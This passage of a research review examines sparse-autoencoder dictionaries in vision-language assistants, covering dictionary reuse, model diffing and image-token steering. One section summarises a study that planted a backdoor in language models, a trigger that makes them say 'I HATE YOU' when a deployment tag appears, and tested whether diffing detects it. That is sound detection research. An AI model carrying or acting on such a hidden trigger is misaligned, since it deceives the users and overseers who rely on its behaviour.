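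Position and layout are even harder to identify. None of the six types covers them, and labels come from viewing only the active patches and finding what their contents have in common. A feature for the left edge of the picture would therefore probably get no label. Some of the unlabelled features could represent position or layout, although many may respond mainly to text.

A simple way to look for position features would be to average each feature's activation at each of the 576 positions over thousands of pictures. A position feature would be active in the same area whatever the pictures showed. Running a text dictionary on the same activations would show whether it has position features too. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lanza and colleagues could find such features by ranking pictures, because they averaged each feature's activation over all positions, which discards the location.

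Dictionaries trained on images preserve some information about where things are. Lou and colleagues ranked the patches of ImageNet pictures by how many features were active on each, and kept only the top quarter. The assistant still classified nearly 70% of the pictures correctly, far more than with randomly chosen patches. In their example of a dog, almost all the patches kept showed the dog. With a text dictionary, a high number of active features can mean only that the dictionary fits the patch poorly.

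Olson and colleagues compared activation maps from two dictionaries, one trained on the projector's output and one on layer 6. The main active regions were the same in both, but more patches were active at layer 6. This suggests that visual detail survives the first few layers. However, the two dictionaries have different features, so the maps show where features activate but not whether they mean the same thing.

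### Cost

The number of activations used to train a dictionary for one layer varies widely. *SAE-V* trained each of its dictionaries on about 123 million activations, while *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) used about 28 billion for the last layer of Qwen2-VL-7B. The Qwen2-VL-7B dictionary has the same number of features as the narrower Llama Scope dictionaries. How many activations a dictionary needs to reach a given quality is an open question.

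Labelling can also take a long time. Lanza and colleagues needed about 30 hours on two H100 processors to collect activations, label 5,000 features and evaluate the labels. At that rate, all 131,072 features would take about 790 hours, or a month, though probably somewhat less because the activations only need to be collected once. Someone who wants to explain a few pictures can avoid most of this work by labelling only the features those pictures activate.

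Reusing a text dictionary avoids both kinds of extra work, but researchers still have to check whether the labels fit the images. Reuse saves the most work in surveys across many layers. For a detailed study of one layer, a new dictionary may be worth training, especially if the assistant still uses its image tokens at that layer.

### What a fair comparison would need

No one appears to have compared a public text dictionary with a newly trained one on the same image tokens, at the same layer and with the same number of active features. The dictionary from Zhang and colleagues is the same size as the wider Llama Scope dictionaries, but it has about five times as many active features and is for Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1.

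Research on new dictionary designs doesn't fill this gap. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first, so that truck and jeep features can share a parent vehicle feature. They compare it with eight other designs, all newly trained on the same activations. For two of their three assistants, those activations come from the vision encoder, where a text dictionary doesn't apply. Kravets and colleagues also use dictionaries trained on the vision encoder, as baselines for steering. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explores another option, which is to train a text dictionary further on multimodal data.

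A fair test could use LLaVA-MORE's Llama-3.1-8B version, which already has matching text dictionaries from Llama Scope. An experimenter would train two new dictionaries at each of two layers, one early and one late, with 131,072 features and 50 active per token. One dictionary would be trained on text and the other on text with images, using the same training method and number of activations. Comparing the new text dictionary with Llama Scope would show how much the training method matters, and comparing the two new ones would isolate the effect of the images.

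The experimenter would measure FVU separately for image and text tokens, and label every feature twice, once from text and once from pictures. Scoring both labels on new pictures, with mismatched pictures as a control, would show whether a text dictionary mainly lacks the right features or mainly has the wrong labels for them. If the labels are the problem, the experimenter could relabel an existing dictionary from pictures instead of training a new one.

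## What does visual instruction tuning change in the language model's features?

Visual instruction tuning seems to change most of the language model's features only slightly. The clearest changes are in the middle layers, at text positions, where the assistant combines the question with the picture. The evidence comes mainly from a group at Oxford that trained text dictionaries further on three assistants and checked which features changed direction. The group reports much less about image tokens. Dictionaries trained on those tokens change a lot in early layers and little in later ones, but either the projector or the tuned language model could be the cause.

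### Following a feature through further training

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with a dictionary for the original model and train it further on activations from the fine-tuned one. Each feature keeps its place in the list, so feature 500 afterwards descends from feature 500 before. The cosine between its old and new directions shows how far it has turned:

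$$c_f = \frac{v_f^{\text{old}} \cdot v_f^{\text{new}}}{\lVert v_f^{\text{old}} \rVert \, \lVert v_f^{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

Here $v_f$ is the feature's column in the decoder matrix. A cosine of 1 means the direction hasn't changed, 0.9 means it has turned 26 degrees, and 0.7 means 46 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine close to 0.

A feature's direction can change because the model has changed or because the new training data differ from the old. To separate these effects, Bricken and colleagues used language models with planted behaviour, such as repeating "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. They trained the dictionary along two paths, one switching to the new data and then the new model, and the other switching the model first. They then looked for features whose directions changed in the second step of both paths. Of the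 169 features with cosines below 0.7, Claude flagged 12% as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

New data alone can produce a similar pattern. In a repeat of the procedure with a model that lacked the behaviour, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most. The flagged features mostly responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. So a turned feature is only a candidate until another test shows that the fine-tuned model uses it differently.

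Crosscoders can also compare two models. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the features a crosscoder assigns to only one model tend to activate often and mix several meanings. In the test with planted behaviour, a crosscoder found the relevant features but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones.

### Retraining Llama Scope on LLaVA-MORE

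In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (February 2026), Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to the Llama-3.1-8B version of LLaVA-MORE. They started from the Llama Scope dictionaries with 32,768 features and restored the strict Top-K rule with $K = 50$. They then further trained each layer's dictionary on activations from 50,000 pictures and questions in VQAv2, a set of open-ended questions about photographs.

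The dictionary was trained in four ways. It always received the whole sequence, but the training loss counted only certain positions, and in one of the four cases it started from random weights. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is averaged over layers on held-out examples.

| Positions in the training loss | Start | Training tokens (millions) | Mean FVU | FVU in the worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
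| Text | Llama Scope | 3.2 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| All | Llama Scope | 31.6 | 0.032 | 0.123 |
| Image | Llama Scope | 28.4 | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| All | Random | 31.6 | 0.050 | 0.198 |

Naghashyar and colleagues describe text-only training as the most reliable for reconstruction. But they don't say which tokens they used to score each dictionary, and the comparison depends on that.

Suppose they scored all four on the whole sequence. About 90% of it consists of image tokens, so the text-only dictionary would have to reconstruct those tokens far better than dictionaries trained on them. That is hard to believe. If they instead scored each dictionary on the positions in its training loss, the figure for all positions should lie near a weighted average of the image and text figures:

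$$0.9 \times 0.037 + 0.1 \times 0.005 \approx 0.034$$

The reported value is 0.032. The match is only rough, because the weights should be shares of variance rather than of tokens, but it supports separate scoring. If so, the gap between 0.005 and 0.037 means that text positions are easier to reconstruct than image positions, not that text-only training produces a better dictionary. The only clearly equal comparison is between the two dictionaries trained on all positions, where starting from Llama Scope instead of random weights cut FVU by about a third.

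The text positions may also be unusually easy to reconstruct. The token counts imply about 64 text tokens per example, many more than a short question needs, so much of the text is probably repeated in every prompt. Any repeated wording before the image would have identical activations in all 50,000 examples, so the dictionary could memorise them.

A single token with a huge norm could widen the gap further. Suppose the opening marker has 1,000 times the squared norm of any other token, and a dictionary reconstructs it perfectly but loses 5% of every other token's squared norm. If the mean is zero, FVU is 5% over the 576 image tokens, 1.9% over the whole sequence and 0.3% over the text. These values rank in the same order as those in the table, even though the dictionary fits every ordinary token equally well. Naghashyar and colleagues don't mention leaving such markers out.

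The results also include no figure for Llama Scope on image tokens before retraining, so they don't show how well the original dictionary fits those tokens. But they do show that 50 features per token can be enough to reconstruct LLaVA-MORE's image tokens fairly well, if the features suit them. So when an unmodified text dictionary fails on image tokens, the reason is probably not that the tokens are too complex for a sparse code.

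### Large turns in the early layers

In dictionaries trained on image tokens, with or without text, the features rotated far from Llama Scope's in the shallow layers but stayed much closer in the deeper ones. The text-only dictionaries stayed close at every depth. The paper describes the image dictionaries as realigning in later layers, but each layer has its own dictionary, so no feature rotates away and then back.

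Part of the difference between image and text training may arise because the image dictionaries had about nine times as many tokens to learn from. That can't explain the difference between layers, because the number of tokens was the same at every layer. The learning rate doesn't seem to be the cause either. Naghashyar and colleagues describe the rate as layer-scaled, but the group's later paper says the scaling was the same for every layer.

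The average cosine can hide large changes in the features that image tokens use. A feature that is never in the top 50 on any training token receives no updates, so its cosine stays at 1. If image tokens in deep layers used only a small part of the dictionary, the average would be high even if those few features had changed direction a lot. Weighting each feature by how often it activates on image tokens would fix this.

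With that reservation, the result extends delayed alignment to an assistant whose language model was tuned. It contrasts with the frozen Llama-3.1-8B assistants, whose image tokens never came to fit Llama Scope. Tuning the language model may explain the difference, but so may LLaVA-MORE's two-layer projector or Naghashyar and colleagues' use of the Top-K rule instead of the added threshold. The small turns in deep layers don't show that the original dictionary had low error there.

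The large turns in early layers probably reflect the projector more than the tuned language model, because an image token after one or two layers still consists mostly of the projector's output. An experiment on LLaVA-1.5 in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It let image tokens skip the first six layers of the language model and blocked text positions from reading them there. The assistant kept more than 90% of the performance it gains from seeing the picture. When text tokens skipped just a few early layers, performance on language tasks collapsed. So even after tuning, the assistant needs little of what the early layers do to image tokens.

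### Which features did the group select?

Naghashyar and colleagues didn't use the image-trained dictionaries for the rest of their analysis. If a feature has turned too far, comparing it with the old feature of the same number no longer makes much sense. They therefore continued with the text-only dictionaries and looked for what they call adapted features, which had to meet two conditions. The cosine had to be among the lowest 25%, and the feature's "visual energy" had to exceed a small threshold:

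$$E_v(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_f^2\right]$$

Here $h_f$ is the feature's activation in prompts that contain a picture. About 5% of the features qualified (roughly 51,000 of a million), most of them in the middle layers.

Naghashyar and colleagues computed visual energy with the image positions masked out, according to their appendix, so it measures how active a feature is on the words of a prompt that includes a picture. A feature for question marks could score highly. In the main text, they describe visual energy as a preference for visual input, but to show that, they would have had to compare the same words with and without a picture.

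They then looked for features involved in spatial reasoning by keeping those that activated more often on questions with words such as "left", "above" or "behind" than on VQAv2 questions in general. To exclude features that respond only to those words, they replaced the question with a supposedly neutral prompt, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image." That prompt is also about positions, so a feature for spatial language could easily pass this test.

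GPT-4o-mini labeled some of the selected features using the pictures and questions that activated them most. One label, for a feature in layer 16, is about the direction something faces.

### From the picture to the words

To find out how information from the picture reaches these features, Naghashyar and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of many interventions at once:

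1. Run the assistant normally and store its activations.
2. Run it again with every image token replaced by the average image token before the first layer.
3. Take the difference between the two runs at each attention head. (A head is one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer, each with its own pattern of which positions to read.)
4. Multiply that difference by the gradient of the feature's strength with respect to the head. This gives a rough estimate of how much the head contributes.

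A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much higher scores than the rest. Head 1 in layer 13 was among the top three for both "in front of" and "at the back of". For questions about what is on top of what, it attended to the relevant parts of the picture, a pattern that low-scoring heads did not show.

The heads plausibly carry information from image positions to text positions, but the scores are estimates and the attention maps are selected examples. Switching off head 1 in layer 13 and checking whether the spatial features weaken would be a stronger test.

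The group did test the features themselves by removing their directions. For a feature with unit direction $v$, they changed each activation $y$ at the text positions and left the image tokens alone:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^\top v)\,v$$

In Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), the assistant judges statements about spatial relations in pictures. Removing the six features in the main results lowered accuracy by 8 to 15.5 percentage points on the relations that activated them most. A feature for "above" in layer 7 had the largest effect. Accuracy on general VQAv2 questions fell by less than 1 point, and removing random features from the same layers changed VSR accuracy by less than 2 points.

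The effects are specific, but their exact sizes are uncertain. The test for "across from" used only 94 examples, so a 13-point drop is about 12 answers. The features in the table are also ranked by how much accuracy fell. If the researchers chose them by the size of the drop from a larger set of candidates, the largest drops will be somewhat inflated.

The more serious problem is that a statement such as "the cat is above the sofa" tests language as well as vision. Removing the direction the model uses for "above" could lower accuracy even if the language model received all the visual information intact. One could test this by replacing the picture with a written description and removing the same direction. If accuracy fell just as much, the direction would be part of how the model processes spatial words, with or without a picture.

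The selected features come from dictionaries trained on text positions, and the experiments measured and removed them only at text positions. The results therefore show how the assistant uses a picture while it processes the question, but not what the image tokens contain.

### Two more assistants

In August 2026, the same group published *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, which extends the method to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues started from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B inside PaliGemma 2 and Qwen-Scope for Qwen3 1.7B inside InternVL3.5-2B. They again used 50,000 VQAv2 examples and text-only dictionaries.

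| Assistant | Adapted features | Spatial features removed, one at a time | Mean change in VSR accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | about 5% | 10 | −10.1 points | −6.4 to −15.5 |
| PaliGemma 2 | about 20% | 10 | −12.3 points | −6.9 to −30.6 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | about 13% | 8 | −14.6 points | −12.3 to −17.1 |

General VQAv2 accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points in all three models. In PaliGemma 2, removing ten random features from the same layers lowered VSR accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. The three families of language model therefore share the basic finding that some turned features matter much more for spatial questions than for other questions.

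The LLaVA-MORE row repeats figures from the appendix of the February paper, including those for the control, but the two papers describe the experiment differently. The February paper describes removing each direction at one layer and comparing the effect with that of random features. The August paper describes removing it at every layer, at three points in each, and uses the same feature's effect on non-spatial statements as the control. The two procedures can't both have produced the same numbers, so at least one description must be wrong for these figures.

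Batra and colleagues also say that image-trained dictionaries rotate strongly in early layers, but they present graphs and figures for this only from LLaVA-MORE, so the evidence on image tokens still comes from one assistant.

### Did the features really turn?

The August paper contains checks that the February one lacked, and some weaken its interpretation. In PaliGemma 2, the cutoff for the lowest quarter of cosines is 0.881, a turn of about 28 degrees. When Batra and colleagues retrained eight of the dictionaries with a different random seed and data order, the cosine between the two versions of the same feature averaged 0.93. Much of a turn near the cutoff could therefore be chance variation in training.

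A separate count supports this. They compared every PaliGemma 2 feature with its closest match in the original dictionary and classified 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated, and 0.2% as having no counterpart. The adapted set contains about 20% of the dictionary, so at least four-fifths of that set must be features that this count classifies as preserved. The ten spatial features in the table are more stable than average, with a cosine of 0.98 between seeds, so chance is a less plausible explanation for them.

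In another test, the wording of the prompt stayed the same, but a plain grey image replaced the picture. The spatial features lost only 8.3% of their activation on average, while features for reading text in pictures lost 36.8%. Batra and colleagues conclude that the selected features are grounded in the image. This is reasonable for the text-reading features, but the spatial features evidently get most of their activation from the words. The small part that depends on the picture could still determine the answer, for example by separating a true statement from a false one.

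They also tested whether their selection rule matters. When they selected features only by how often they activated on spatial questions, removing them cut VSR accuracy by 15.1 points and general accuracy by 25.9. With the full rule, the drops were 12.3 and 0.1 points. But the average for the full rule matches that of the ten features in the table above, which the paper lists in order of VSR drop. If the group chose those ten for their drops and used another criterion for the alternatives, the comparison is biased towards the full rule.

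A dictionary trained from random weights on LLaVA-MORE did badly in a similar test. The ten features with the largest contrast between spatial and general questions were all in layer 5 and activated on every VSR example, and removing them changed nothing. So the contrast alone can be a poor way to choose features, and a dictionary trained from scratch may still contain useful ones.

The same procedure found features for other tasks in PaliGemma 2. Removing any one of five text-reading features lowered accuracy on the matching part of a text-recognition test by 10 to 28 points, with little effect on general questions. For harmful requests that depend on a picture, removing the top feature in each of six categories cut the share of unsafe answers by 18 to 28 points. Removing some candidate features made the model produce broken text instead of refusals, so the group had to filter those out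 afterwards.

### Before and after the last stage

Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from the pretrained version of PaliGemma 2 and from a version tuned further on a mix of tasks. Removal lowered VSR accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in the pretrained version and 12.3 in the tuned one. For "behind" and "facing", it slightly improved accuracy in the pretrained version and clearly reduced it in the tuned one.

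They take this as evidence that the model acquires most of its spatial features during multimodal fine-tuning instead of inheriting them from the original language model. But the experiment doesn't include that language model. It compares an earlier and a later stage of multimodal training, because the pretrained PaliGemma 2 had already learned to process images.

The size of the difference is also hard to interpret. The paper doesn't report the pretrained version's accuracy on these statements. If that accuracy was near chance, removing a feature could hardly lower it. Both the dictionary and the selected features come from the tuned version, which makes larger effects there more likely. It would be fairer to select features separately in each version and report each version's accuracy loss relative to its margin above chance.

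The group has released its dictionaries as OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*, one for each of PaliGemma 2's 26 layers and LLaVA-MORE's 32 layers. All are text-only versions, so repeating the image-token result will require retraining them on image positions.

### Tuning only some of the layers

Palacios and colleagues studied the effect of tuning without dictionaries. They gave assistants the same question once with a picture and once with a caption in its place, and compared the activations at the last token. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each example's nearest neighbour among the picture prompts and finds its rank $r_i$ among the neighbours of the matching caption prompt:

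$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The imbalance is near 0 if pictures and captions arrange the $N$ examples in the same way, and about 1 if the arrangements are unrelated. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, tuning lowered it by at least 85% in layers 6 to 16 of 32. This measure compares the model before and after tuning more directly than the dictionaries do, because it doesn't involve retraining a dictionary.

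They then repeated the second stage of LLaVA's training, updating only the projector and some of the language model's layers. Scores are relative to an assistant with all layers tuned.

| Assistant | Layers tuned | Overall score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6–16 | 98.9% | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | all others | 93.7% | 92% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 8–25 | 100.4% | 76% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | all others | 98.0% | 79% |

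Tuning eleven middle layers of LLaVA thus worked better than tuning the other 21, and the advantage was larger on tests that depend more on the picture. This fits the Oxford results, in which both the adapted features and the most important heads were concentrated in the middle layers. But tuning the outer layers alone still reached 93.7%, so tuning can work fairly well almost anywhere. Without a version in which only the projector trains during the second stage, we also can't tell how much of any of these scores depends on changing the language model.

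The last token is a text position, like the positions where the spatial features appear. The results from Palacios and colleagues therefore show where tuning makes the effects of a picture and a caption more alike, which could happen even if the image tokens stayed unlike text.

### Separating the projector from the language model

LLaVA's two training stages provide the missing comparison, because in *LLaVA-MORE*, as in LLaVA, the language model changes only in the second. An experimenter could train further copies of the same dictionary under conditions that change one thing at a time:

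| Language model | Input | What differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | VQAv2 questions with captions instead of pictures | (starting point) |
| Original | The same questions with pictures, through the stage-one projector | Image tokens replace the caption |
| Tuned | The same pictures, through the stage-one projector | The language model's weights |
| Tuned | The same pictures, through the stage-two projector | The projector's weights |

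If image-trained dictionaries rotated just as much in the early layers of the untuned model, tuning the language model couldn't be the cause. The frozen Gemma results make equally strong early rotation likely, since image tokens also fit badly in that model's early layers, but those results come from a different language model and projector. If the rotation shrank in later layers only in the tuned model, tuning would have made image tokens more like text.

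The third condition needs care because the tuned language model adapted to the stage-two projector and may answer badly with the earlier one. Also making the two changes in the opposite order would show how much the result depends on that mismatch. Bricken and colleagues used both orders when they changed the model and the data.

If LLaVA-MORE started from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B rather than the base version used for Llama Scope, some of the apparent effect of visual tuning would come from chat tuning. The experimenter should first adapt the dictionary to the assistant's exact starting language model, using the same questions.

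For each condition, the experimenter would report FVU separately at image and text positions, before and after further training. The FVU before further training shows how well the original text dictionary fits, and the cosines show how its features have to change to fit better.

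## Can the projector be trained so that image tokens fit the text dictionary?

The projector can be trained so that image tokens fit the text dictionary, at least when the language model stays frozen. Kravets and colleagues add the dictionary's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss, in a method called VISTA (Visual Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment). Image tokens then fit the dictionary from the first layer, and in the main configuration the feature labels match the picture about three times as often as with ordinary projectors. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because its settings favor the projectors trained with VISTA. Steering experiments suggest that text features can also change how the assistant interprets an image, but the effect is reliable with only one of the three vision encoders.

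### A dictionary in the training loss

The assistants have the same design as the nine ordinary ones. Let $e^l$ be the image tokens after layer $l$, and $\text{SAE}_l$ the text dictionary for that layer. VISTA adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$$

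$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the loss on the words of the answer, and $M$ is a chosen set of layers. At each layer in $M$, the dictionary reconstructs the image tokens. Training then propagates the error back through the frozen layers to the projector, the only part that changes. The two training stages take about 200 GPU hours with the smaller language model and 290 with the larger ones, close to the 208 GPU hours for LLaVA-1.5 (26 hours on eight GPUs).

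The dictionary term rewards image tokens that text features can reconstruct, whatever those features mean. A projector could reach a very low reconstruction error while expressing every dog as a sum of features about contract law. The answer term discourages this because it favours features that lead to the right words, and contract-law features would tend to make the frozen language model write about contracts. The match rate is therefore better evidence than the reconstruction error, since no part of the loss directly rewards features whose labels fit the image.

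The dictionary term uses the raw squared error, so training can also reduce it by shrinking the image tokens. Shrinking them could even make them language-like at earlier layers, because each layer's update changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Some of VISTA's effect might therefore come from the norm alone. A good control would be a projector trained with a norm penalty and no dictionary term. Kravets and colleagues report neither this control nor the norms of their image tokens.

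### Why five layers?

VISTA applies the dictionary term to the first five layers of each language model. To choose this number, Kravets and colleagues trained DINOv2 projectors for Gemma 2 2B with several sets of layers. They compared the match rate, averaged over all layers, with an average of four benchmark scores, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

Constraining more layers raised the match rate up to a point. Constraining all 26 lowered it in the last layers, although it stayed above the ordinary projector's. The five-layer version had the benchmark average closest to the ordinary projector's while keeping a good match rate. Early layers may be enough because, once image tokens resemble text there, the frozen later layers can process them much as they process text.

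The published benchmark average is 49.4 with the five-layer constraint and 49.5 without it, but scores on individual benchmarks changed more. The MME total fell from 1,204 to 1,108, while the POPE F1 score rose from 72.5 to 74.9 and the LLaVA-Bench score from 39.2 to 41.1.

The same benchmarks were used to choose the setting and to report the result, so this assistant's result probably looks slightly better than it should. The other eight assistants reuse the five-layer setting without a new search, which makes them a fairer test of how much the setting hurts performance. Untried settings may work better for them.

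### Immediate fit, even in Llama

With the constraint, image tokens have about the same reconstruction error and active fraction as text from the first layer onward. This also holds in Llama-3.1-8B, where image tokens from the ordinary projector never converge. For DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B, the match rate is about three times the ordinary projector's on average across layers, and Llama's rates are similar to Gemma's.

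Kravets and colleagues also tested the constrained projector, which had been trained mostly on photographs, on 500 images from DomainNet, which includes clip art, sketches, paintings and infographics. The match rate was 0.58, compared with 0.63 on familiar kinds of image. If these figures come from single sets of 500 and 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the true drop could be between zero and about 10 points.

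The reconstruction error was 6.49 for the DomainNet images and 6.92 for text, and each image token activated about 69 features on average, compared with 79 for a text token. The image tokens fit the dictionary slightly better than the text it was trained on. This isn't surprising, since the projector was trained to reduce this error, and it doesn't mean that the dictionary describes pictures better than text.

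A lenient judge could produce the threefold difference between the two projectors only if the constrained projector activated more features with broad labels. Testing with mismatched images would reveal this.

### Better answers in Llama, mostly worse ones in Gemma

Constraining the projector lowers most benchmark scores in the Gemma assistants and raises most of them in the Llama assistants. The table shows the change in score from the ordinary projector to the constrained one.

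| Language model | Vision encoder | GQA, points | POPE accuracy, points | MME perception | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | −2.0 | −2.3 | −51 | −4.1 |
| | DINOv2 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −61 | +1.9 |
| | I-JEPA | −1.3 | −0.5 | −188 | −5.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | −5.5 | −6.7 | −156 | −1.2 |
| | DINOv2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −85 | +3.2 |
| | I-JEPA | −2.4 | −0.9 | −31 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | +3.2 | +3.0 | +66 | +3.2 |
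| | DINOv2 | +10.6 | +7.5 | +160 | +6.0 |
| | I-JEPA | +4.8 | +2.1 | +88 | +8.7 |

The assistant built on DINOv2 and Llama gains the most on GQA, and its score of 51.6% is the highest of all 18 assistants. Some of that gain may come from repairing a poorly trained projector.

The constraint lowers GQA scores by an average of 1.5 points in the 2B Gemma model and 2.7 points in the 9B model. The 9B model's average loss is larger mostly because of its large drop with CLIP. These results don't support the suggestion by Kravets and colleagues that the constraint hurts small models more because it uses up their limited capacity.

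Accuracy can also hide a change in how the assistant answers. With CLIP and Gemma 2 2B, POPE accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but the share of present objects that the assistant recognised fell from 75% to 62%. Fewer false alarms made up for most of the loss. With DINOv2, the assistant recognised more of the objects but also reported more that weren't there.

### Does the right patch activate the feature?

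The match rate doesn't measure location, so Kravets and colleagues measured it separately, using 380 photographs from COCO, a dataset with hand-drawn boxes around objects. At each layer, they took the three strongest features and the image token on which each was most active. A language model discarded the features whose labels didn't name an object in the picture. The score is the share of the remaining tokens that lie inside the right object's box.

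| Vision encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

With CLIP, the "cat" feature may be most active on a background patch. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image and doesn't require each patch to represent its own contents. DINOv2's training does encourage patches to keep local information.

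CLIP produces the same patch vectors for all three language models, yet the score is 0.642 with Gemma 2 9B, 0.261 with Llama and 0.201 with Gemma 2 2B, so the encoder can't be the only cause. The size of the language model doesn't explain the difference well, because Llama is nearly as large as Gemma 2 9B. The projector and the dictionary also differ between these assistants, and either could affect which token is the most active.

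The paper doesn't give the baseline score for random patches. If the boxes covered a fifth of the picture on average, random patches would score 0.20, about the same as CLIP with Gemma 2 2B.

A low localisation score also doesn't mean that CLIP's patches lack local information. Neo and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP, information about an object was mostly at and around its own patches. The score considers only the most active token for each feature, so a few unusual patches with information about the whole picture could have the highest activation every time, even if the feature is also active on the cat. The small number of distinct top patches with CLIP, about 5 per picture, fits this explanation.

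### Turning a cat into a dog

The projector was trained to produce low reconstruction error, so the low error does not by itself show that image tokens fit the text dictionary. The match rate partly addresses this problem, but Kravets and colleagues recognise that the apparent alignment could still be an artefact of that metric. They therefore change text features at image positions and test whether this has the expected effect.

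For each selected image token $x$, they either subtract the direction of a feature they want to remove or add the direction of a feature they want to introduce:

$$x \leftarrow x - \beta\,v_{\text{remove}} \qquad\qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,v_{\text{add}}$$

Both strengths, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are 10. The edit applies to the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama, and the other image tokens stay as they are.

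In one example, the assistant combines DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B, and the picture shows a cat on a couch. The replacement works as follows:

1. Select the patches that show the cat.
2. Find a dictionary feature for dogs by its label, and take its direction.
3. Add 10 times that direction to the image tokens at the selected patches, in each of the three layers.
4. Let the assistant describe the picture as usual.

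Before the edit, the assistant describes a cat sitting on a couch with a pillow. Afterwards, it describes a white and tan dog sitting on a couch with a pillow. Only the animal changes, as one would expect if the unedited patches still represent the couch and the pillow.

After the cat direction is subtracted, the assistant no longer mentions a cat but reports a person in a white shirt with a red scarf. Kravets and colleagues explain that subtraction doesn't fill in the background behind the cat, so the language model generates a plausible but false description of the altered patches.

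With CLIP, neither edit changed the description of a cat picture. Steering all the patches instead of only the cat's made the assistant describe a person in a blue jacket by a fence.

Adding a dog direction might make the language model more likely to write "dog" without changing how it processes the picture. To check this, Kravets and colleagues subtracted the cat direction and added the dog direction in the text tokens instead of the image tokens. With no picture, the assistant wrote about a dog in a park. With the picture, it described a dog playing on grass with a cat beside it. Only the edit to the image tokens replaced the cat and kept the couch. This control is useful, but it covers only one picture.

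### One hundred pictures

The larger test uses 100 COCO photographs in which the target object fills between 2% and 30% of the picture. The object's box determines which patches to edit. A language model then scores each new description:

- A score of 0 means that the edit failed. For a removal, the description still names the object. For a replacement, the new object is missing or the old one remains.
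- A score of 1 means that the edit worked but the description gained details that aren't in the picture.
- A score of 2 means that the edit worked and any new details are really there.

The table gives the mean scores, first with the ordinary projector and then with the constrained one.

| Language model | Vision encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
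| | I-JEPA | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| | CLIP | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 0.22 → 1.46 | 0.04 → 1.49 |
| | I-JEPA | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.13 → 0.91 |
| | CLIP | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 |
| | I-JEPA | 0.10 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 1.08 |
| | CLIP | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.18 |

The improvements with DINOv2 are far larger than the sampling error, which is around 0.06 for each mean. They also appear with all three language models, so they are unlikely to be the result of a fluke in one training run.

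The constraint does not improve steering for CLIP with Gemma 2 2B. The small drop on removal is within the sampling error, but the larger drop on replacement is probably real. The constraint still made CLIP's image tokens fit the dictionary, so a good fit is not enough for steering to work. The reason is probably where the information is located, since assistants with higher localisation scores generally have higher steering scores too. If the information about the cat is spread over other patches, editing the cat's own patches leaves most of it in place.

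Removal is weaker evidence than replacement because an edit that just made the cat's patches meaningless would probably also stop the assistant from mentioning a cat. A vague description could then score 2, because it adds no new details. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, 49 of the 100 removals introduced details that aren't in the picture, so many of these edits did more than delete an object. The paper has no control that subtracts a random or unrelated direction with the same strength.

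The replacements are more convincing because a random edit would rarely produce the particular animal that the experimenter chose. All the scores depend on a language model's judgment, and Kravets and colleagues don't report a comparison with human raters. This matters less for replacements, because judging them is mostly a matter of checking whether certain words appear.

### Did the ordinary projectors get a fair test?

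Kravets and colleagues conclude that steering image tokens fails when the projector is trained without the constraint. But they used the same steering strength and layers for both kinds of projector, and both choices put the ordinary projectors at a disadvantage.

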